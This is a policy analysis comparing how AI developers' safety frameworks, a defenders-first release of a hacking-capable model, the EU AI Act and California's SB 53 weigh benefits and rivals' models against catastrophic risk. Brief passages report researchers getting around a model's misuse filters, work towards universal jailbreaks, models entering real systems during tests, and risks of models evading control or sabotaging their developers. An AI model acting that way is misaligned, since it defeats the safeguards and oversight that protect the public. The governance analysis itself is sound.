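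Google does not say who makes up the "appropriate governance function" that decides what is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the stronger security standard but objects that the framework does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, found that recent frameworks from five developers had "weak teeth" and sometimes did not make clear who has the authority to decide.

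### Microsoft: benefits as an extra hurdle

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which shares its title with an OpenAI document, makes benefits an additional requirement for release. Staff who recommend deploying a model must show that safeguards have reduced its risk to low or medium, that its "marginal benefits" outweigh "any residual risk", and that it can be deployed securely. Because all three conditions must be met, no benefit can excuse a high risk, and a medium-risk model with little use should fail.

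Microsoft's wording also avoids the bias of comparing a model's total benefits with only the risk it adds. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives, but other companies' models would save 9,400 of those people anyway. Its marginal benefit is 600 lives. If its residual risk is 1,000 expected deaths, the model would pass a test that counted all 10,000 lives but fail Microsoft's test, read literally. This is arguably too strict, since some of those deaths might also happen without Microsoft's model. Microsoft does not explain how to calculate marginal benefit or residual risk.

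When Microsoft rates a model's risk, it considers what the model adds beyond "currently available tools and information", including models whose weights are already public. A rival's dangerous open model could therefore lower the rating from high to medium, which would satisfy the first condition without any new safeguards. This is a weaker form of competitor clause, and it does not require Microsoft to tell the public that a rival's model changed the rating.

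If Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are adequate. This is the clearest promise to halt among the five companies, and it resembles the Seoul rule on residual risk. It works best for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, where Microsoft has described each risk level. Microsoft is still researching what would be acceptable for loss of control and harmful manipulation, so requiring low or medium risk means little in those two areas.

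Microsoft's executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also check that the recommendation reflects a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities and mitigate its risks. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, but not its reasons for thinking the benefits are large enough.

### xAI and Amazon: no benefit clause

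xAI changed its policy twice in less than a year. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) promised to outline "quantitative thresholds" that the company might use. A December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), was designed to comply with California's law. The current one, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. It mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no numbers for them.

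Under the current text, xAI proceeds with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". It promises to consider the scale and probability of harm, the strength of its safeguards and a safety margin, but does not list benefits or competitors' conduct. If a risk is too high, xAI may restrict the model to trusted users, limit its features or repeat the assessment, but it must not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

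This rule is worded strictly, but it depends almost entirely on what xAI considers acceptable and on who makes that judgement, which it does not disclose. With this much discretion, xAI has little need for a benefit clause. If it privately accepted a risk because a model was valuable or a rival was ahead, outsiders could point to little in the text to show that it had broken the rule.

xAI's wording leaves room to justify added risk after release. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, so it does not commit to a shutdown even in that case. The word "unjustifiably" implies that some increases are justified, perhaps by benefits to users, but xAI does not say what could justify one.

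Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, has no benefit clause or explicit competitor clause. If a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds and Amazon cannot appropriately mitigate the risk, the company "will not deploy the model" until it has added adequate safeguards. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision. Amazon does not promise to stop developing the model.

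Like Meta in 2025, however, Amazon defines its thresholds by comparison with what already exists. A model reaches the threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction only if it helps a non-expert substantially more than "other publicly available research or tools", for which Amazon gives the example of internet search. If a rival's chatbot also counts, a careless rival could release one that gives similar help and so keep Amazon's model below the threshold. Amazon's promise not to deploy would then not apply. Amazon could fix this by stating that its baseline excludes other AI models, as Google does.

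### The five policies compared

The "trigger" is whatever allows benefits or other companies' models to affect a decision.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Stated limits | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | General intention to consider benefits | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | High or critical models need safeguards that reduce risk to "moderate or lower" before release | Report on each frontier release, with reasons |
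| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Benefits of open weights, or weak safeguards on similar public models | Unnamed "governance function" | Remaining risk must be "acceptable", but no ceiling on what benefits may outweigh | No duty to disclose use of the clause |
| xAI, June 2026 | None stated | Not named | Risks must be "acceptable" | No duty to publish the reasons for a release |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Benefits required for every recommended release; open models can lower the risk rating | Executive officers or delegates | Risk must be low or medium, otherwise a pause | Evaluations and risk classification |
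| Amazon, February 2025 | No benefit clause; public tools count in the thresholds | Senior leadership | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Evaluation information at launch |

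## Releasing models with hacking ability to defenders first

Defending computer systems is the strongest argument for releasing a dangerous model. A model that can find security flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, so defenders who get it first can fix flaws before attackers find them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can start immediately, while defenders still have to write patches and persuade people to install them. Keeping the model secret doesn't help much if other developers will soon build something similar, because defenders then lose their head start.

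But the defensive argument justifies giving access only to people who can fix software, and only as much as that work requires. It also weakens once attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic began in April 2026 with a release that fit these limits well, then widened access in stages. The argument supports some of those stages much better than others.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

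On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as able to surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some might release their models carelessly.

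Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

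This was close to the narrowest release that could have worked, because the partners maintain much of the software that attackers would target. Some outside developers supported the restriction, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied the company for two months to get access. Anthropic suggested that it might eventually be better for an independent body to run such projects.

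### A decision outside the scaling policy

Anthropic states in the model's system card, the technical report published with it, that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card's assessment under the policy covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research. It does not cover people using the model for cyberattacks, the risk that led Anthropic to restrict it.

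Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to test Mythos Preview against, so as far as hacking was concerned, the company could have sold the model to anyone in April. Anthropic deserves credit for holding back anyway, but the policy also set no conditions for ending the restriction. When Anthropic formally determined that the model's benefits justified its risks, it did not weigh the danger of cyberattacks against the value of better defence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all include cyberattacks in their policies.

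Anthropic uses a separate framework for legal compliance. It defines catastrophic risk more broadly, to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could do either, but the benefit clause is in the scaling policy, not this framework.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is some of the best evidence that defenders gained something they could not get from a public model, although the two searches covered different versions and may have involved different levels of effort.

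Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs. By 22 May, fixing flaws was going much more slowly than finding them.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
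| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. For flaws of every severity, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes 97 patched out of 1,596 disclosed, or 6%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites the same share and adds that less than 1% of all discovered flaws have been patched. The under-1% figure is less informative because the 10,000 flaws that partners found were in their own software, and the dashboard counts only open-source repairs.

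Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and much of that period remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fixes. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

As a rough estimate, the 6,202 candidates contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws if the share of correct findings holds. Even if maintainers made all 75 repairs in the six weeks after launch, they fixed only about 12 flaws a week. Fixing the rest within a year would require about 75 repairs a week, and fixing them within six months would require about 150.

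Publishing a patch can also create danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was and many users take weeks to install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a disclosed Windows flaw. A program that finds flaws faster than people can repair them is therefore safe only while attackers lack similar tools.

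Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos and already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, but the result suggests that defenders could gain a lot without Mythos. Open-source projects mainly lacked people to check and repair flaws, and giving more organisations a better tool for finding flaws would not fix that.

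### Who gained access, and whether defence required it

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | The same |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that diverts cyber requests to a weaker one |
| 21 August | Business customers | Security scans by Mythos 5, without direct use of the model |
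| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals | Three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks |

The June expansion to more organisations had a strong defensive justification. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The original partners could not have repaired these organisations' private code. The new partners also had to meet security requirements before getting access, which reduced the chance that someone would steal or misuse their access.

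The public release a week later is much harder to justify as defence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model. Existing partners received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 was released to everyone. When Fable 5's filters detected a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Because of those filters, Fable 5 gave defenders little of the ability that made Mythos valuable to them. Axios quoted an Anthropic manager as saying that the filters might also divert some legitimate security work. The public gained a better model for programming, research and office work, and Anthropic gained a product to sell. Those may be good reasons to release a model, but the defensive benefit did not require a public release. Anthropic later stretched the original justification by calling Fable 5 "the first step"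 towards spreading Mythos-level defence. The best argument for that description is that better filters may also make it safer to give defenders wider access.

The timing also raises questions about the safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" them. On 9 June, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

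The final tests may have finished in that week. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that disables safeguards across a wide range of requests. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic published no cyber threshold or required score that would show what had changed in seven days. In November, it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

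### The government suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

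Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a problem with the public version. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. If Anthropic had released only the restricted version, this dispute would probably not have arisen.

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by appealing to marginal risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed". Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5.

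Anthropic compared the models on the same task, so the result is good evidence about this particular technique, but it is weaker evidence about Fable 5 as a whole. The underlying model was much better at hacking than the public alternatives, so the comparison holds only while nobody finds a broader way around the filters.

### Defence without direct access

In August, Anthropic described a plan to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user has little opportunity to steer the model.

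Connecting Mythos to Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, was the best-designed of the later expansions, and Anthropic might have been able to do it sooner. Claude Security was already running on a public model in May. Adding Mythos then could have helped many more organisations during the months when their head start mattered most, although Anthropic may have needed that time to make the scans safe.

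The company also created a $35 million fund for open-source security, which addresses the shortage of repairs more directly than another round of access would. However, the fund pays in Claude credits, so it helps maintainers only to the extent that AI can check and fix flaws for them.

The October expansion restored direct access for a wider group. Some security professionals need to use the model directly because scans cannot replace all defensive work. A team testing a company's network, for example, has to try different approaches and respond to what it finds. Anthropic's three levels let these professionals apply for access suited to their work. Whether the benefit justifies the added risk depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and whether it keeps those who only need scans at a lower level.

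### How long defenders stayed ahead

The public got a Mythos-class model nine weeks after Anthropic announced the restricted release, less than the 90 days developers conventionally have to fix a reported flaw. Fable 5's filters preserved some of the defenders' advantage, but only as far as the filters worked.

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyberattacks, in early September, about five months after Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra also had safeguards against misuse. The defenders' lead ends when attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards, and there is no clear date for that.

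There is less evidence of misuse than of benefits. Anthropic's updates on the programme between April and August describe no attack by a customer using a Mythos model. That is mildly reassuring, but a company may not notice a careful attacker, and restricting customers does not prevent incidents like those in 2026 when models entered real systems during tests. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations warning that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. This forecast is about AI in general, so it doesn't show that the restricted release caused harm. If the forecast is right, early access for defenders is more valuable and public release is more dangerous.

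### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started giving vetted defenders special access before Anthropic did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 and that the company planned to expand it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by early June.

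OpenAI says the programme should reduce obstacles for defenders while still prohibiting data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. As the programme grew, OpenAI gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testers in the US and UK so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

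A larger programme can include independent researchers and small security firms that would have had little chance of joining Anthropic's first group, but it also gives attackers more opportunities to get in. OpenAI's terms for business customers make a customer's answers and attestations on an intake form part of the agreement. This gives OpenAI grounds to act against a customer who lied, but it will not stop a determined attacker unless OpenAI also checks the answers.

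OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no exception for defensive use, so its usual safeguard requirements for a model rated High apply even if the users are defenders. Vetting users can be one of those safeguards. OpenAI can then justify access by arguing that vetting lowers the risk, and doesn't have to show that the benefit to defenders outweighs a danger it has left in place.

### Meta's promise to compare attackers and defenders

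A defender-first release depends on how much a model's hacking ability helps attackers and defenders. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises to "rigorously study" this when a model reaches the cyber threshold, taking into account both groups' motivation, funding and skill. Meta will also consider a separate form of access for defenders, including big software companies, popular open-source projects and firms that sell security services.

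A study of whether releasing a model to defenders first gives them an advantage should consider how people actually work. A model might find flaws equally well for both sides and still help attackers more, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a maintainer may have hundreds to fix. Anthropic's open-source figures suggest that the study should measure how quickly defenders can repair software as well as how many flaws they find.

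Meta must conduct the study, but then only has to "consider" separate access. Meta does not say what result would justify or rule out a release, and the framework doesn't expressly require it to publish the comparison.

Meta's ordinary release rule would still apply, however large the benefit to defenders. But Meta rates a model's risk for a particular form of release, so a model too dangerous to release to the public could be acceptable to release to a small group of vetted defenders.

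## Exceptions in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has no benefit clause for the most capable AI models. A company that signs the Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. The Act does contain exceptions based on benefits for some other uses of AI, but a public authority decides whether they apply.

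### Duties for the most capable models

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's 2026 definition of frontier AI. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure as having systemic risk.

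Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them from attack. The article does not specify how much risk is too much.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter goes into much more detail, with ten commitments that cover the whole life of a model (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

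The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the company sets its own criteria for deciding whether risks are acceptable, and describes and justifies them in its safety framework. It must define "risk tiers" for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

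METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such a tier. A model reaches the draft's cyberattack tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient.

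The Code sets no common limit on risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closer to one, since companies were to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale" and follow any official guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final rules on acceptance omit these provisions, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger. Companies must still interpret the Code in line with guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the Office could narrow the differences later.

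When a company compares a model with its criteria, it must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins at 60 on a hacking test, and the company's past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to 10 points. The company should then treat a score of 50 as reaching the tier. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but under this rule uncertainty counts against release.

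If the company finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will, Measure 4.2 requires it to make the risk acceptable before proceeding. The company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so it is broader than Google DeepMind's rule on misuse.

A company can also change its criteria under the Code. The hypothetical developer that raised its cap from 0.1% to 0.5% a month before a release could try this, but it would have to justify the new limit, record how and why it had changed the framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change.

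### What the AI Office sees

By the time a model goes on the market, the company must normally give the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also identify foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, and describe how the company made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding.

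The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The public receives only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

This gives the AI Office much better information than most company policies promise to the public. However, a company does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office may also learn little about a model that a company uses only internally, because the report's deadline depends on the model going on the market.

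### Benefits in the drafts and the final text

The rules on accepting risk, deciding whether to proceed and giving reasons do not mention benefits. The final chapter encourages companies to develop safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical research. This affects which safeguards a company chooses, but not how much risk it may accept.

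The drafters had earlier given benefits a larger role.

| Version | Benefits | Decision to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Companies "encouraged" to consider the benefits of deployment and those lost through safeguards | Each company describes the conditions under which it will not proceed |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Not mentioned in the commitments | A comparison of risks with the company's criteria helps "inform the decision" |
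| Final text, July 2025 | Not mentioned in the rules on acceptance | The company proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable |

Even the second draft did not contain a full benefit clause. After a decision to stop, a company could resume only if it showed that the risks were below the unacceptable level. It could discuss a model's benefits in its report, but those benefits did not justify a risk above that level.

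The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped benefits from the commitments, but its acceptance test only informed the decision to proceed, which left room for other considerations. The final wording closes that gap by making acceptable risk a condition for proceeding.

The Code gives little support to a company that argues a risk is acceptable because its model is so useful. A risk tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk", and a benefit does not lower that level. Companies must also interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They may use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four that the Code names.

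As under the Seoul commitments, benefits may influence where the limit is set but do not excuse crossing it. The finding that Anthropic's scaling policy calls for, that benefits justify the risks, would not by itself satisfy Measure 4.2. Both tests can apply because Anthropic's legal compliance framework is a separate document.

### Comparison with models already on the market

Similarity to an existing model can reduce a company's duties under the Code, but usually only if the existing model is safe. A company may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

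- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk
- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk

The company then doesn't need independent outsiders to evaluate the new model before release. It can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary, but it must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

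The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Rivals rarely share that much information, so in practice companies can mostly use only their own models as references. This exception is the reverse of a competitor clause, because it lets a developer do less only if somebody has already made a similar model safe.

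The second draft was less strict. For example, a company could justify a less detailed report by arguing that its model was well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to others on the EU market. In this example, the company did not have to show that the other models were safe, although a recital referred to models "already deployed safely".

The final Code's security rules depart from this principle. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model, so the exemption makes sense for theft. But the downloadable model does not have to be safe, so one careless release can remove the security duties for every weaker model. The Code also does not explain how to classify a model that is weaker than the downloadable one overall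 but better at biology. The exemption also removes the duty to protect against sabotage by a company's own models, which a rival's release does not prevent.

Rivals can also affect the risk estimate. The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which suggests absolute risk. But it also says a model can create a weapons risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and it does not specify the baseline. A company could argue that a rival's model had already lowered those barriers. It would have to include that argument in its justification, so the AI Office would at least see it.

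### Two exceptions that public authorities control

Article 46 lets authorities allow a high-risk AI system before it has passed its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include some that employers use for hiring and some that help run critical infrastructure. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, but for a few purposes it lets police identify people in public places in real time, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a photograph of a suspect.

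The table compares both exceptions, as adopted in 2024, with the Code's rule for going ahead.

| | Article 46 | Article 5 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Not specified, presumably the supplier or user | Police | Nobody |
| Who decides | National market surveillance authority | A court or an independent administrative authority | The company |
| What the applicant or company must show | Exceptional public reasons, and a system that meets the Act's requirements | Strict necessity and proportionality for a listed purpose | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin |
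| How long permission lasts | A limited period while the assessment continues | No longer than strictly necessary | No fixed end, but regular reassessment |
| What happens on refusal | The system waits for its assessment; any emergency use stops | Any urgent use stops and police delete the data | The company must reduce the risk before proceeding |

activeMind.legal's *Article 46* reproduces the permitted reasons: public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, and the protection of "key industrial and infrastructural assets". Ordinary commercial benefit is not on the list, although a government could try to stretch the last item to help an important company. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, lawmakers created the exception because rapid access to new technology "may be crucial for health and safety".

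Article 46 postpones the procedure, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It cannot permit a system that fails them, however large the benefit. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. In an emergency, police and civil protection services can use a system before requesting permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the services must stop using the system and discard the results.

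Article 5 requires police to weigh the benefits of live identification. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. In urgent cases, police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours.

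This weighing is much narrower than the one in Anthropic's Risk Reports. A judge can ask whether scanning one railway station for one afternoon is likely to find a particular kidnapper, while Anthropic has to assess the value of its position in the whole industry. The judge's question is easier to answer, so a weak justification is easier to reject.

### What applies now

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but the conformity assessments that Article 46 allows authorities to postpone are not yet compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, Article 46 has little to waive, so we cannot yet tell whether authorities use it sparingly. The Digital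 Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For suppliers, the ban covers systems built for that purpose, and general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. A supplier of a general image generator can therefore defend itself by showing that its safeguards are reasonable, but not by showing that its product is useful.

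### Are the exceptions too wide?

Most of the controversy concerns Article 5. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places, but national governments wanted exceptions for the police. Civil-liberties groups worry that police will install cameras and software for rare emergencies and later find more uses for them. Supporters of the exceptions reply that a complete ban would stop police from using the technology to find a kidnapped child or prevent an attack. Both concerns are reasonable, and requiring a court's prior permission addresses the worry about wider use only if courts examine requests carefully. National authorities must report on police use every year, which should make it easier to see whether courts are doing so.

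Governments may also try to avoid the rule rather than stretch its exceptions. In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition for minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Such offences are not on Article 5's list, and civil-liberties groups argued that the law violated the Act. But the ban covers only systems that identify people without significant delay, so whether they are right depends partly on how quickly police compare the images.

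*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) discusses a broader exclusion, which removes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act altogether. A government that can plausibly describe a use as national security does not need permission under Article 5 or Article 46.

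## Exceptions, waivers and release standards in US law

California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but neither law limits how much risk the framework may accept. A developer can therefore put a benefit clause in its framework, use the clause, and still comply. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, but the final version of the law leaves it out. Federal agencies have separate rules for waiving safeguards on the AI they use themselves. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

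### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and comply with a framework that, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the review of risks before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself.

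SB 53 lets the company decide what to write under each heading, sets no risk threshold, and does not specify when a model is too dangerous to release. A framework that let the company release a model above the framework's own threshold whenever the benefits justified the risk would still comply, because the law only requires a description of how the company approaches the decision.

This makes strict promises legally riskier than loose ones. Suppose two companies each want to release the hypothetical model with a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first company's framework sets a fixed cap of 0.1%, so releasing the model would break the law. The second company's framework allows it to exceed 0.1% when the benefits justify it, so it could judge in good faith that they do and release the model lawfully. A lawyer advising the first company would have good reason to suggest adopting the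 same exception.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047. Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own words, as the Midas Project did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The California legislature also acknowledged the limits of transparency when it found that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks (bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Because that sentence is in the bill's findings, it may help a court interpret an unclear provision, but it does not create a duty of care.

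SB 53 is stricter about the argument that a rival's model already provides the same dangerous information. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Dangerous information does not count if the public can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answers fall outside the definition. It could still use a competitor clause when it decides which safeguards to apply.

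The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion is complete, so nobody has to apply for it or show that the activity is worth the danger.

### Changing the framework and describing it falsely

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no test that the justification must pass.

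The hypothetical developer that raised its cap from 0.1% to 0.5% could try to exploit this by changing the cap on 1 March, releasing the 0.3% model on 2 March, and publishing its reasons on 31 March. It would have to summarise its assessment of the model's catastrophic risks by the day of release, so the public might learn about the risk weeks before learning why the cap had changed. California's attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, which on 2 March would still have been the old one. SB 53 does not clearly settle the point. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to send its new framework to the regulator within five business days.

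SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

These rules cover claims about risk better than claims about benefits. A company would probably violate them if it publicly called a model safe while hiding a dangerous test result. Exaggerating how many lives the model would save might not be a violation, although a court could find that the exaggeration misled the public about how the company manages risk. The judgement that benefits justify a risk is hard to prove false because it is mostly opinion.

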